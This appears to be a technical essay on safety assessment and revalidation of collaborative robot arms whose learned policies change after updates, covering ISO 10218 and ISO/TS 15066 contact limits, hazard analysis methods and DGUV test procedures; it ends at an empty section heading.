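Suppose the integrator assumed that the gripper's rounded housing would touch a hand first. After an update, the arm holds each part at a new angle, and an edge with a contact area of 0.3 square centimetres is in front as the arm moves to the fixture. If the pressure limit for a brief impact is 380 newtons per square centimetre, the permitted force is 0.3 × 380 = 114 newtons, and the maximum speed under the formula is 0.55 metres per second. The safety controller still permits 1.35 metres per second. At that speed, the model's predicted pressure is about 930 newtons per square centimetre, nearly two and a half times the limit.

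Behrens and colleagues propose a higher pressure limit for impacts on the back of the hand, 470 newtons per square centimetre, which would allow 0.68 metres per second. Under either limit, the arm has to slow to about half its old speed, even though its path and programmed speed may not have changed.

With limits of 280 newtons and 380 newtons per square centimetre, contact area affects the permitted speed only below about 0.74 square centimetres, where the speed falls in proportion to the area. Above that size the force limit is stricter, so changing the grasp from one broad surface to another does not change the permitted speed. An integrator could use this threshold to judge which changes of grasp need attention.

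But even 0.55 metres per second is too fast, because the specification does not allow sharp contact at any speed, and Behrens and colleagues classify contact areas of around half a square centimetre as sharp. An integrator who had foreseen the edge would have had to cover it, change the grasp or keep hands away from it.

A pressure limit derived from one probe also may not transfer well to a part with a different shape. Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, pressed three square probes against the arms and hands of 11 men. Just above the elbow, the standard 14-millimetre probe caused pain at 64 newtons on average. A 7-millimetre probe caused pain at 20 newtons, as expected, but a 24-millimetre probe caused it at 32, half the force of the standard probe. The study is small and its explanation for this result is tentative.

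### A hand with nowhere to go

Because of the fixture, the arm can trap a hand. A trapped hand cannot recoil, so m_H becomes infinite in the formula and μ rises from 0.57 kilograms to the robot's full 12. The arm may then move at up to 0.30 metres per second if the limit is 280 newtons, or 0.15 if it is 140.

It is hard to say which limit applies. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, note that the specification defines the two kinds of contact twice, once by whether the body part can recoil and once by recoil and duration together. Many robot arms sense a collision and spring back at once. If such an arm strikes a trapped hand, the contact is brief but the hand cannot recoil, so the contact fits neither category. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* counts this case as transient. Zanella and colleagues recommend the stricter limit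 wherever the robot could trap someone. A speed of 250 millimetres per second, the standard's ceiling for "reduced speed", passes on one reading and fails on the other.

Kirschner and colleagues also tested the formula by running four commercial arms into a measuring device that stood in for a trapped hand. They chose speeds between 0.28 and 0.40 metres per second to keep the force at 280 newtons, but the measured forces ranged from 228 to 427 newtons. At the same speed, every arm hit 61 to 135 newtons harder at the test position nearer its base. They concluded that integrators should measure the force on a trapped hand instead of using the formula.

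If an update to a learned policy moves the path 20 centimetres closer to the robot's base, a contact could exceed the limit even though the speed, gripper and part are unchanged.

Part of the reason is that the robot's effective mass depends on its posture. A more exact formula is

m_u = 1 / (uᵀ Λ⁻¹(q) u)

where q is the set of joint angles, u is the direction of the impact and Λ⁻¹ describes how readily the arm's contact point gives way in each direction. For an arm made by Franka Emika, Kirschner and colleagues obtained 2.9 kilograms from this formula and 5.5 from the specification's simple rule. But when they raised the speed to suit the lower mass, the measured force reached 413 newtons, so the better formula did not rescue the model.

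*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) makes the opposite complaint, that the specification's speed limits are "severely conservative", because the simple rule usually overestimates the robot's mass and the model assumes a collision without any rebound. Zanella and colleagues refute the objection about rebound, because the force peaks when the tissue is most compressed, before any rebound. They accept that the mass is usually too high, but warn that the rule underestimates it in some postures. The error hardly matters for a free hand, but for a trapped one, doubling the effective mass from 12 to 24 kilograms cuts the permitted speed from 0.15 to 0.10 metres per second on the stricter reading.

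Posture also determines which part of the body the arm can reach. Zanella and colleagues calculated speed limits for a Franka Emika arm without a tool. The limits averaged about 1.5 metres per second for a brief impact with the chest and 0.22 for the face. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition requires a specific assessment of contact with the head and face. If the arm learns to lift its elbow while the worker leans over the fixture, an assessment that ruled out contact with the head no longer describes the application.

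### Keeping a distance

Speed and separation monitoring aims to prevent contact with a moving robot altogether. The integrator calculates a protective separation distance, and the robot must begin to stop as soon as a person comes closer than that. Hartmann and colleagues report that the calculation is now in a binding annex of Part 2. In simplified form, for constant speeds, it is

S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z

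Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r is the robot's speed, T_r is the time the system takes to react and T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop. S_s is the distance the robot travels while stopping. C allows for how far a person can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects them, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions of person and robot.

Suppose the worker walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, the arm moves at 1 metre per second, and the system reacts in 0.1 seconds. After a policy update, the arm travels stretched out, so it takes longer to brake.

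| Part of the distance | Original posture | Learned posture |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | 0.3 s | 0.5 s |
| Person walks during reaction and stopping | 0.64 m | 0.96 m |
| Robot moves before it reacts | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Robot moves while stopping | 0.15 m | 0.25 m |
| Allowances for intrusion and measurement | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Required distance | 1.19 m | 1.61 m |

Most of the increase comes from the worker, who keeps walking for another fifth of a second. If the sensor still triggers the stop at 1.19 metres, the worker can reach the arm before it stops, because the two can together cover up to 1.31 metres in that time. That figure includes no allowance for intrusion or error.

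An update can cause this failure if the integrator got the stopping figures by timing stops along the original path, because a new posture can make those figures wrong. Figures from the arm's worst case, at full speed, load and extension, already cover the new posture. Under the 2025 edition of Part 1, manufacturers have to publish stopping data at 33, 66 and 100% of each of these values, unless the robot has a safety function that limits its stopping time or distance. With such a function, the safety controller prevents any motion that would make the arm overrun the limit. The 0.3 seconds then hold for any policy, and an arm that learns to stretch out will have to travel more slowly.

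The distance between person and robot also has to be measured from the space the arm actually uses. Švarný and Hoffmann (2018), in *Safety of human-robot interaction through tactile sensors and peripersonal space representations*, noted that light curtains and safety scanners monitor only coarse zones, and that cameras able to track a person's limbs did not then have a safety rating. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, report that certified systems that track people in real time have since come onto the market. An integrator who uses fixed zones draws them around the space the arm is expected to occupy. If the arm learns to swing its elbow 20 centimetres outside that space, the worker is 20 centimetres closer to it than the calculation assumes, unless the safety controller also limits where the arm can go.

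A system can lower the robot's speed limit continuously as a person comes closer, instead of using a single stopping distance. Parma and colleagues give the usual formula. With their values for a UR10e arm, including a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, the formula allows about 1 metre per second when the person is 1.5 metres away, 0.56 at 1 metre and almost nothing at half a metre. The robot gets much less done where people work close by. In a simulation of 15,000 seconds, the arm averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed 41 laps of its task. A controller that could swerve around the person completed 994, but Parma and colleagues warn that unconstrained swerving can confuse the worker or run the arm into fixed equipment.

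The worker at the example bench stands within the arm's reach all day, so distance monitoring alone would keep the arm almost motionless. This method is better suited to protecting a colleague who walks up, or to letting the arm speed up when the worker steps away.

### Leading the arm by hand

Švarný and Hoffmann describe hand-guided control as a mode in which the arm makes no independent movements. The learned policy does not control where the arm goes in this mode, so an update cannot make the mode more dangerous.

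Not every correction counts as hand guiding. A worker who switches the arm into a guiding mode and leads it to the fixture is using hand-guided control, but one who pushes against an arm that is still following its policy is in contact with a moving robot, so the force and pressure limits apply. Those limits also apply to nudges that blend the worker's movement with the robot's own. Some designs combine the two methods. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) describes a controller that lets a person guide the arm while keeping its speed below the limit from the contact formula.

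The protection also ends when the worker lets go. The policy then takes over from wherever the worker left the arm, perhaps in a posture the integrator never examined. The limits describe collisions, so they do not cover the strain of guiding an arm many times a day. Zanella and colleagues say that current standards include little on sustained contact of this kind, which can overload joints and muscles even when no single push is painful.

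### Robots too weak to do much harm

A Class I robot under the 2025 edition can produce at most 50 newtons, so a policy cannot make it exert more, whatever the policy has learned. Hartmann and colleagues report that Part 1 now contains a binding test method for the class.

However, the class describes only the bare robot, so it cannot account for the gripper or the workpiece. A force of 50 newtons on the 0.3-square-centimetre edge gives a pressure of 167 newtons per square centimetre. That is just within the limit of 170 that Behrens and colleagues propose for pinching the back of the hand, but more than three times the 50 they propose for the temple. At the same force, a finer edge would exceed the limit for the hand too.

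The arm in the example is a Class II robot and could do much more harm than its limits permit, so the worker's safety depends on its safety functions. A high Performance Level means the safety controller will very reliably hold the arm to 1.35 metres per second, even if that is no longer the right speed.

### Which limits hold for any policy

The safety controller can keep the arm below a set speed, inside a set space and within a set stopping time, because all three concern the arm's own motion, which it can measure. As long as the safety functions work and nobody changes their settings, these limits hold whether the policy is frozen, was released last week or changed a minute ago.

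The claim that a contact at the permitted speed will stay below the pain limit is less robust. It also holds only if a blunt surface strikes first, the part has the shape and weight the integrator planned for, the arm's posture does not make it effectively heavier, and the contact is with a hand that can move away rather than a trapped hand or a face. A typical safety controller measures none of these, so the arm can turn a part edge-first while every monitored value stays within its limit.

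An integrator can remove some of these assumptions by setting the speed for the worst case. Zanella and colleagues calculate that a Franka Emika arm would have to keep to 0.15 metres per second if any contact might be with the face, and to 0.10 if it might also trap the person. These speeds apply whichever part of the body the policy brings the arm close to. But at 0.10 metres per second, carrying a part 60 centimetres from the tray to the fixture takes six seconds, compared with less than half a second at 1.35.

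Even the slowest of these speeds assumes a contact area of about one square centimetre, so it does not cover contact with the edge. The integrator has to change the hardware to address that hazard. The 2025 edition lists rounded edges, larger contact surfaces and soft coverings among the ways to make contact less harmful. A gripper whose jaws accept the part in only one orientation and enclose its edges would protect people more, because the policy could not then lead with an exposed edge, whatever path it learned.

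## Hazard analysis for a robot whose behaviour changes

The integrator's risk assessment makes assumptions, such as which surface of the robot will strike a hand first. After a policy update, the integrator has to determine which parts of that assessment are still accurate.

Hartmann and colleagues report that Part 2 of ISO 10218, like Part 1, now leaves the method of risk assessment entirely to ISO 12100. Part 2 does, however, specify the inputs the integrator must use. It lists 22 kinds of task, up from ten in 2011, and the new ones include changing the application and integrating software. It also requires an assessment of contact between robot and person, covering force, pressure and whether the contact is brief or lasting.

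### The ISO 12100 procedure

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 cites the 2010 edition of ISO 12100. ISO (2025) issued a draft of the next edition in October 2025, which keeps the same five steps in the same order:

1. The designer sets the limits of the machine. Use limits cover the intended use, foreseeable misuse and the people involved, including their training and which hand they favour. Space limits cover the machine's range of movement and the room people need around it. Time limits cover how long the machine and its wearing parts should last.
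2. The designer identifies hazards in every phase of the machine's life, from transport to scrapping, by listing the tasks people perform in each phase and working out how each task could hurt them.
3. The designer estimates the risk of each hazard from the severity of the harm and its probability. The probability depends on how often people are exposed, how likely a dangerous event is, and whether they could avoid the harm.
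4. The designer evaluates each risk and decides whether to reduce it.
5. The designer reduces the risks that are too high. Changing the design comes first, then guards and protective devices, and finally warnings and instructions. The designer repeats the procedure until the remaining risk is tolerable.

At the example bench, rounding off the fixture's steel edge takes priority over adding a protective stop, which takes priority over posting a warning sign. If an update makes the arm approach from the left, telling the worker to keep their left hand clear would be the quickest response but the weakest.

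The draft treats restrictions on artificial intelligence, such as the type of training data, as part of the use limits. It counts a user who makes safety-relevant modifications as a designer, so a factory that retrains its own arm may have to carry out the procedure itself. According to its foreword, the draft also adds a reference to "self-evolving behaviour" to the hazard identification clause, under the item that the definition of "malfunction" cites for examples. This placement is awkward because an arm that has learned to approach from the left, as the worker taught it, is not malfunctioning. An analyst who looks for hazards only among malfunctions would miss any hazard this behaviour creates.

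### The argument that nobody can assess a task in advance

Eder and colleagues argued in 2014 that this kind of assessment conflicts with teaching robots new tasks on the spot. They were discussing the draft of ISO/TS 15066, most of which is now in Part 2. Their argument has four premises:

1. Experts identify hazards and assess risks for the particular task that the robot and the operator share.
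2. To do so, they need the hardware, software, workplace and task description in finished form before the robot goes into service.
3. They can predict every hazardous operating condition at that stage and counter it.
4. When a robot learns on the spot, the operator identifies, defines and teaches the task after the robot has gone into service.

If the approval depends on the first three and the fourth is true, the approval cannot cover the new task. Eder and colleagues conclude that somebody must assure the safety of each newly learned task and of the learning itself, and that at least some of this work may have to be done while the robot is running.

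The integrator could assess an envelope instead of a trajectory. This would cover every position the arm can reach, the highest speed the safety controller permits, the heaviest part, and every way the gripper can hold it. If all of that is acceptable, the path the policy chooses within the envelope would not matter.

Experts may not need a finished task description to analyse a robot's hazards. ISO 12100 calls for a range of movement, which is less than a path. Integrators also already assess workers, whose movements nobody can specify. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (2021) points out that the standards explicitly require the analysis to cover workers' mistakes as well as the normal workflow. A robot arm's movements are easier to limit than a person's because a safety controller can keep the arm inside a set space.

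Approving an envelope of behaviour still requires prediction. An envelope contains far more situations than a single path, and somebody has to work out the worst of them. It also bounds only the quantities that somebody thought to include. An integrator who limits position and speed but forgets the angle of the part has approved an envelope that lets the arm move with a sharp edge facing forward. If nothing enforces the limits, an update can take the arm outside the envelope without anyone noticing.

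Analysing the limits on the robot's behaviour therefore works for corrections to a known task if hardware or the safety controller enforces every limit that matters. It doesn't work when an operator teaches the robot something new, the case that worried Eder and colleagues most. If the worker teaches the arm to pass them a screwdriver, its tip is a hazard that the limits set for the old parts didn't take into account.

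Eder and colleagues suggest runtime monitors as a remedy, drawing on a 2007 proposal by the computer scientist John Rushby for "just-in-time certification". Engineers write the safety requirements in a formal language and derive from them a program that checks the robot's behaviour and blocks violations. The monitor has to check only what the robot is doing now, which is much easier than checking everything it could do. But the engineers still write the requirements beforehand, so the monitor enforces only the limits they set and cannot block a hazard they left out. Live risk scoring has the same limitation. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (2025) estimates hazards from features of the scene and the person, using rules of thumb that someone must choose in advance.

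### The bench before and after an update

ISO 12100 distinguishes a hazard, such as a sharp edge, from a hazardous situation, in which a person is exposed to it. A policy update changes who is exposed to a hazard, where and how often. It seldom creates the hazard itself: in this example, the sharp edge was on the part before the update.

Suppose the integrator assessed the arm when it approached the fixture from the right. After two weeks of corrections, the arm runs a new version of the policy. It now approaches from the left, grips each part at an angle near one end, and raises its elbow while the gripper is over the tray.

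| Hazardous situation | First assessment | After the update | Does the row reopen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gripper clamps a hand against the fixture | The gap closes on the right, where the integrator measured the force | The gap closes on the left, where the worker reaches for finished parts | Yes. Nobody has measured the force there, and a hand is there more often |
| The edge of a part cuts a hand | The rounded gripper housing leads | The edge leads on the way to the fixture | Yes. The injury could be worse, and the old speed limit assumed a blunt surface |
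| The arm strikes the worker's head | The whole arm stays below the face of a worker leaning over the bench | The elbow rises to face height | Yes, unless a monitored height limit already keeps the elbow lower |
| A part falls on the worker | The gripper holds the part by its middle, away from the worker | The gripper holds one end and swings the part towards the worker | Yes, for the probability. The part is no heavier and falls no further |
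| The empty gripper bumps a hand that is free to move | The speed limit suits a blunt contact | The same surface leads at the same speed limit | No |

In the clamping row, the update changes two inputs to the probability. The worker's hand is in the gap more often, and it is harder to pull away when the arm arrives from an unexpected side. The assessment in the head row still holds if the integrator set a height limit in the safety controller, because no later policy can raise the elbow past that limit. If only the old program kept the arm low, the assessment no longer applies.

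A change in the arm's direction can make a dropped part more hazardous even when speed and height stay the same. A part that slips out 30 centimetres above the bench takes about a quarter of a second to fall. If the arm is moving at 0.85 metres per second, the part travels another 21 centimetres horizontally as it falls. On the old path it would land on an empty stretch of bench, but on the new one it may land on the worker's hand.

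A high success rate in testing does not resolve any of the hazards in these rows. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes evidence about a learned policy as evidence about one component, whereas conformity with a standard depends on the whole system under its operating conditions.

The wording of a safety requirement also affects whether it still works after an update. Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots*, give a similar table for a spot-welding robot that exchanges workpieces with an operator in a shared area. In one row, the operator approaches that area while the robot is elsewhere. If the robot is bringing a workpiece, it must switch to power and force limiting until the operator has left. The requirement refers to areas and to what the robot is doing, not to a path, so it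 would still make sense if the robot learned a different route, but would fail if the robot learned to hand over the workpiece somewhere else.

### Correcting the arm is a task with its own hazards

The draft of ISO 12100 includes teaching and programming among the tasks that a designer must examine. Correcting a learned policy should be examined with them, although the worker does it during production. Gleirscher and colleagues recount that in the 1980s workers often taught robots by demonstration inside the cage, with the robot at full power. Simulation and other programming techniques have since replaced this rather unsafe practice. A worker who pushes a moving arm to correct it is again teaching a powered robot at close range, though the arm is now weaker and has contact limits.

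If each of the forty corrections in the example was a push, the worker deliberately touched a moving robot forty times in two weeks. An assessment that treats contact as a rare accident underestimates this exposure. The timing adds risk, because people correct an arm when it is already doing something wrong. Eder and colleagues warn that an arm that learns by reinforcement has to try undesirable actions as well as desirable ones, and that the person nearby needs protection while it does.

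An update also creates a hazard when workers keep habits they formed under the old policy. Eder and colleagues write that people read purpose into the movements of a machine that seems to adapt, and form expectations that only experience can change. A worker who has watched the arm approach from the right thousands of times may rest their left hand beside the fixture, where it will be in the way if the new policy brings the arm in from the left. The worker who made the corrections may expect some change, but a colleague on the next shift may not. After every release, the integrator could show each worker the new path and then run the first cycles at reduced speed.

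Lesage's *Considering human/machine interactions* lists failure to train the operator among the unsafe actions that can lead to hazards. In its analysis of a generic robot cell, one possible cause is that nobody has noticed the need for training, as can happen with new starters and new assignments. An update to the robot's policy is another such occasion, because the worker's job title and bench stay the same and nothing prompts a supervisor to arrange training.

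Workers' corrections can also make the robot faster but less safe. Suppose the arm makes a wide detour to stay clear of the worker's other hand, and the worker, who has a quota to meet, keeps pushing it onto a shorter path. The training system records these pushes as expert corrections, which some methods automatically label as good. ISO 12100 ranks safety above performance, usability and cost, but a tired worker may put speed first. The integrator can't dismiss this as improper use, because the standard's definition of foreseeable misuse includes whatever results from "readily predictable human behaviour". One precaution is to hold back any correction that raises speed or reduces clearance until an engineer has reviewed it.

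The factory also cannot treat a lack of complaints as evidence of safety. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) had 44 people sort crates in virtual reality while a humanoid robot carried crates to and from them. The participants judged whether the robot kept enough distance. One group answered a prompt after every third crate, and the other gave feedback whenever they chose. The prompted group gave more feedback, about nine ratings per person compared with five, but on average 93% of it was positive, compared with 78% in the other group. The voluntary ratings also matched people's reported feelings of safety much more closely.

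Coroiu and colleagues point out that the prompts appeared just as a job was finished, which may have encouraged approval. The robot also stopped automatically whenever anyone was within a metre, so participants could reasonably call any distance sufficient. Even so, the result is a warning for a factory that plans to seek approval by asking "was that all right?" at the end of each cycle. Coroiu and colleagues also reviewed 20 earlier studies and found only one that measured perceived safety.

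### Three methods for finding hazards

ISO 12100 requires the designer to identify hazards systematically but does not specify how. In practice, analysts rely largely on experience and simple tools such as checklists, according to *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) calls the standard's procedures quite generic and notes that researchers have adapted more structured methods to robots. These methods differ in how much of an analysis remains valid after a policy update.

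Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each component of a machine could fail and the consequences of each failure. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Part 1 of ISO 10218 now includes it as a means of verification. At the bench, it suits the brakes, the gripper and the sensors. A policy update does not change how these components can fail, but it can change the consequences. For example, a dropped part may now fall towards the worker.

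FMEA is of little use for analysing the policy itself. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) explains that FMEA relies on modules that engineers can examine separately, while a learned policy turns observations directly into actions. An analyst could enter "policy gives a wrong command" as a failure mode, but that entry would cover nearly every accident the arm could cause. It would also miss the clamping hazard in the example, where every component works and the arm does what the worker taught it.

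A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, starts from what the system should do. A team of experts combines each function with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "early" to imagine how it might deviate. Gleirscher and colleagues give the example of a robot's speed, for which the analyst considers an arm that is too fast, too slow or too late for its task. At the bench, the team would use "more height" to identify the elbow near the worker's face, and "other than the intended angle" to identify the exposed edge. They could find both hazards before any update, without knowing what the policy would learn, so HAZOP is a good way to draw up an envelope.

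HAZOP's weakness is that it assumes problems arise only from deviations from intended behaviour. After several rounds of corrections, the factory may have no current description of what the arm should do, leaving the team nothing to compare its behaviour with. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) extend the method to cover how the system learned. Their example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find its dock. They analyse the whole vehicle, the process of developing its learned component, and the component's inner workings.

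Qi and colleagues redefine the guide words for the development process. "Less", which in a chemical plant might mean too little water, here means too little data, and "part of" means an incomplete definition or setting. They call low accuracy in recognising objects a latent hazard, because it cannot hurt anybody directly, and list labelling mistakes among its causes. The same guide words apply readily to corrections. "Less" could mean too few corrections with a nearly empty tray. "More" could mean that one shift's corrections outnumber everyone else's. "Part of" could mean a success signal that checks where the part ended up but not its route. This analysis can identify a bad batch of training data before anyone trains on it, though it doesn't predict the next policy.

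System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats accidents as failures of control rather than failures of parts. The analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls what, then works out whether harm could follow if each control action were missing, wrong, badly timed or applied for too long, and what could cause each unsafe action. Gleirscher and colleagues note that this method makes it easier to find cases in which nothing breaks and the system meets its requirements, but the result is still unsafe.

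Several groups have applied STPA to robots that work near people. *An STPA safety analysis case study of a collaborative robot application* (Adriaensen, Pintelon and colleagues, 2021) analysed a heavy-load arm on a mobile base, but was limited to one controller. *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot* (Pissoort, Vanoost and colleagues, 2023) also covered an autonomous mobile robot. Lesage examined a handover between an operator and a robot. Grabbing a component is unsafe if the operator has not yet let go, and releasing it is unsafe if nothing else is holding it. An early release could happen because the component is too heavy, slippery or the wrong shape, or because the robot doesn't check whether its grip is secure.

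Much of a hazard analysis still applies after a policy update. The list of unsafe actions stays the same, because releasing a part over somebody's hand is unsafe whichever policy commands it. The analyst needs to review the causes again, since the new policy may introduce new ones, for example by gripping parts by the end. Lesage adds that recording which cause leads to which hazard helps to show what a change affects.

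A policy update could fail to trigger the usual repeat of STPA. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies the method to systems with machine learning, the analyst repeats the process after changing the control structure. But that structure looks unchanged when a policy is updated, because the new version sits in the same box of the diagram, with the same arrows in and out. The integrator would have to treat every release as a reason to repeat the search for causes.

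The diagram can also include the training process, with the worker's correction as one of its control actions. The analyst would then consider what happens if the worker corrects the arm to save time, or fails to correct it because it passes too close only when the worker is looking away. Of the three methods, STPA deals best with learning from users because it can treat the worker as one of the controllers. But Lesage found no criterion for when the list of unsafe actions or causes is complete, and examining every combination makes the list grow very quickly.

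### What it costs to assume the worst

Senczyszyn and colleagues adapted STPA to learned policies by replacing much of the reasoning about causes with tests. They trained a simulated drone to fly around trees and deliver a package, divided the flight into phases, and tested how well it avoided obstacles as the wind increased. The drone succeeded in every run at wind speeds up to 2.25 metres per second, in 95% of runs at 4.5, in 55% at 9 and in 40% at 18. They concluded that it was safe to use in winds up to 4.5 metres per second, around obstacles of unchanging size.

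This envelope excludes any day with more than a light wind, but it still looks too wide. In calm air the drone avoided the tree in all 20 runs, but it came closer than the required 25 centimetres. That record is also statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. Senczyszyn and colleagues say their method is not guaranteed to find every dangerous scenario. They propose training in stronger wind to widen the envelope, after which the analysis starts again from the division into phases.

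At the bench, allowing the arm more paths can make each trip slower. On the stricter reading of the limits, the contact calculations in the previous section allow the arm to move at 0.85 metres per second where a hand can recoil and 0.15 where the arm could trap one. The trip from tray to fixture is 60 centimetres. If the arm always takes the same path and could trap a hand only in the last 15 centimetres, the trip takes about 1.5 seconds, ignoring acceleration. If the envelope allows an approach from either side, and the arm may therefore pass close to a clamp and a shelf post, the slow stretch might grow to 35 centimetres and the trip to 2.6 seconds. If the integrator can't rule out trapping anywhere, the whole trip takes 4 seconds.

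Whether this reduces output depends on how long the worker takes per part. Suppose the arm fetches the next part while the worker finishes the last one, and its trips out and back take equally long. If the worker needs 15 seconds per part, even the slowest arm, at 8 seconds for the round trip, is ready in time, so the wide envelope doesn't reduce output. If the worker needs 5 seconds, the worker has to wait for that arm, and output falls from 12 parts a minute to 7.5.

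The integrator can instead keep the speed and narrow the range. Hartmann and colleagues report that Part 1 now covers software limits, which confine the arm to a set space, and dynamic limits, which can change with operating conditions. A software limit on the left of the fixture would keep the clamping row of the table closed for every later version of the policy. However, the arm would never learn to go there, even if the worker pushed it to the left forty times. The integrator therefore has to decide which corrections the arm will be able to follow, before the worker has made any.

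## Validation, and when an update calls for it again

After the integrator has assessed the risks and set the limits, someone has to show that the finished bench stays within those limits. Under Part 2 of ISO 10218, this involves inspecting the installation, testing its safety functions, timing its stops and driving the arm into a measuring instrument. The results describe the application only as it was on the day of the tests. After an update, the integrator compares the new policy's behaviour with those results to decide what to test again.

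### Inspection, functional tests and stopping times

The validation clause in Part 2 is short. Hartmann and colleagues report that the detail is now in Annex H, a table that pairs each safety requirement with ways of checking it. The table runs to about 35 pages in ISO's text of Part 2. The 2011 version of the table was binding. The new one is guidance, so an integrator may choose a different method but still has to check every requirement.

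At the example bench, the integrator first looks for exposed edges and for gaps that could trap a finger, and compares the wiring with the drawings. The integrator then runs functional tests by pressing the emergency stop, stepping in front of the sensor that should halt the arm, and trying to drive the arm past its speed and space limits. Part 2 has a separate clause on checking the settings of the safety functions, because a speed limit can work perfectly and still be set to the wrong speed.

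To measure stopping, the integrator runs the arm at its highest permitted speed with its heaviest load and longest reach, triggers a protective stop, and records how long the arm takes to halt and how far it travels. The integrator then uses these figures to calculate the separation distance. In the United States, OSHA expects the integrator to carry out site acceptance tests and the employer to verify them before the robot first starts work.

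The integrator then has to tell the user what the tests assumed. Hartmann and colleagues report that the instruction handbook must now state the contact limits, contact areas and effective masses for applications that rely on power and force limiting. For applications that rely on distance, it must give the stopping distances and the number of people the calculation allows for. The 2011 edition required only a statement that the robot was suitable for collaboration. The new entries are useful for a robot that learns because they record part of the assessed envelope. If the handbook gives a contact area of two square centimetres and the updated arm moves with a 0.3 square centimetre edge in front, anyone who compares the two can see that the validation no longer applies.

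### Measuring a collision

The 2025 edition made it compulsory to measure force and pressure in contacts between robot and person. The measuring instrument takes the place of part of the body. DGUV, the umbrella association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes one that its research institute developed. Plastic pads and springs imitate how flesh gives, while one sensor measures the total force and another maps the pressure across the surface.

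DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) sets out a procedure that an integrator could follow at the bench:

1. The integrator uses the risk assessment to choose which contacts to measure. A well-designed application may need only a few. DGUV suggests considering a worker who reaches in by reflex, leans over to watch, or tries to catch a falling part.
2. The integrator fits a spring as stiff as the body part at risk.
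3. The integrator clamps the instrument where the hand would be, so that it cannot move.
4. The arm runs into the instrument, which takes at least 1,000 readings a second.
5. The integrator compares force and pressure with their limits. The application fails if either is too high.

If a hand could be trapped, the integrator reads two values from the recording. The peak force must stay below the limit for brief contact, and the force that remains must stay below the limit for lasting contact. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object (peak pressure)*, a protocol from a European project on robot safety, keeps the 2016 specification's half-second boundary between the two. Suppose the gripper presses the instrument against the right side of the fixture, and the force peaks at 190 newtons and settles at 120. Both values pass for the back of the hand, where the limits are 280 and 140.

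DGUV does not let the integrator rely on any speed or force limit that is not a safety function. The integrator has to switch such limits off for the test or assume the worst case. Even if a learned policy usually slows down near the fixture, the integrator has to test at the highest speed the safety controller allows. Because the measurement is taken at that maximum, a later update that makes the policy faster does not invalidate it.

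The measurement depends on where the contact happens, the arm's posture and which surface touches first. ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications* (2023), also known as ISO/PAS 5672, standardises how to measure pinches and impacts and the properties of the instruments. It does not cover how to identify the contacts worth measuring. That choice is made in the risk assessment, and an update is more likely to invalidate it than any other part of the work.

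The readings also carry some error. DGUV reports that instruments from different manufacturers typically differ by 5 to 10% in the maximum force they show for the same load. An integrator who measures 135 newtons against a limit of 140 could therefore get a failing result with another instrument. The method in the Robotic Industries Association's *Testing Methods for Power & Force Limited Collaborative Applications* (2018) also leaves out force from the person's own movement, so a worker who reaches quickly towards the gripper may be hit with more force than the instrument measured.

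### Which changes call for new tests, and who has to act

Part 2 has no clause devoted to changing an application already in service. The obligation to validate again follows from how the standard defines an application, which includes the task program and the workpieces. If either changes, the integrator has a different application. The risk assessment also has to cover such changes, so the integrator should have considered updates before the first one arrives.

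Other clauses indicate what a change affects. A new gripper or a heavier part alters the position of the tool's working point and the payload, which Part 2 treats as separate settings. Moving the tray or the fixture alters the layout, and with it the gaps and separation distances. New settings for the safety functions need their own check. A new task program can change which contacts are possible even if it alters none of these.

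National guidance is more explicit. DGUV's 2017 guide lists reasons why contact forces may change while a robot is in use, including a changed program, changed parts, rebuilding, wear and a crash. It tells integrators that the operating instructions should mention remeasurement after a program change. The guide predates the 2025 edition, but its reasons are physical and still apply. The Robotic Industries Association's report also has an annex on when to test, which treats modification, repair and periodic testing as separate occasions.

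Read literally, DGUV's advice would require someone to measure the forces again after every update, which a factory that retrains its arm each night could not do. DGUV asks for this because the forces may have changed, and after wear or repair it accepts that the robot's internal tests or a few reference measurements may be enough. By the same logic, an integrator who can show that an update cannot have changed the forces has little reason to measure them again, although DGUV itself does not extend this exception to program changes.

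OSHA holds employers responsible for keeping an application compliant after site acceptance. It recommends periodic tests to confirm that the conditions of use have not changed, and advises employers to recheck stopping performance, safety distances and safety settings. An employer who integrates a robot also takes on the integrator's duties. Similarly, DGUV's guide to packaging robots, *Roboter als Verpackungsmaschinen* (2023), treats whoever combines the robot with a gripper and programs its function as the machine's manufacturer under the Machinery Directive, responsible for assessing the risks.

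That test has two parts, joining and programming. A factory that only retrains an arm somebody else built does just the programming, and its position under the guide is unclear. (European law has a separate test for later changes, called substantial modification.) Responsibility is even less clear if an outside company trains the policy on corrections pooled from many sites, because that company has never seen the bench and the factory has never seen the training data. The contract should name one person who may release a new version to the arm, and that person needs access to both the risk assessment and the training records.

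### A decision procedure for updates

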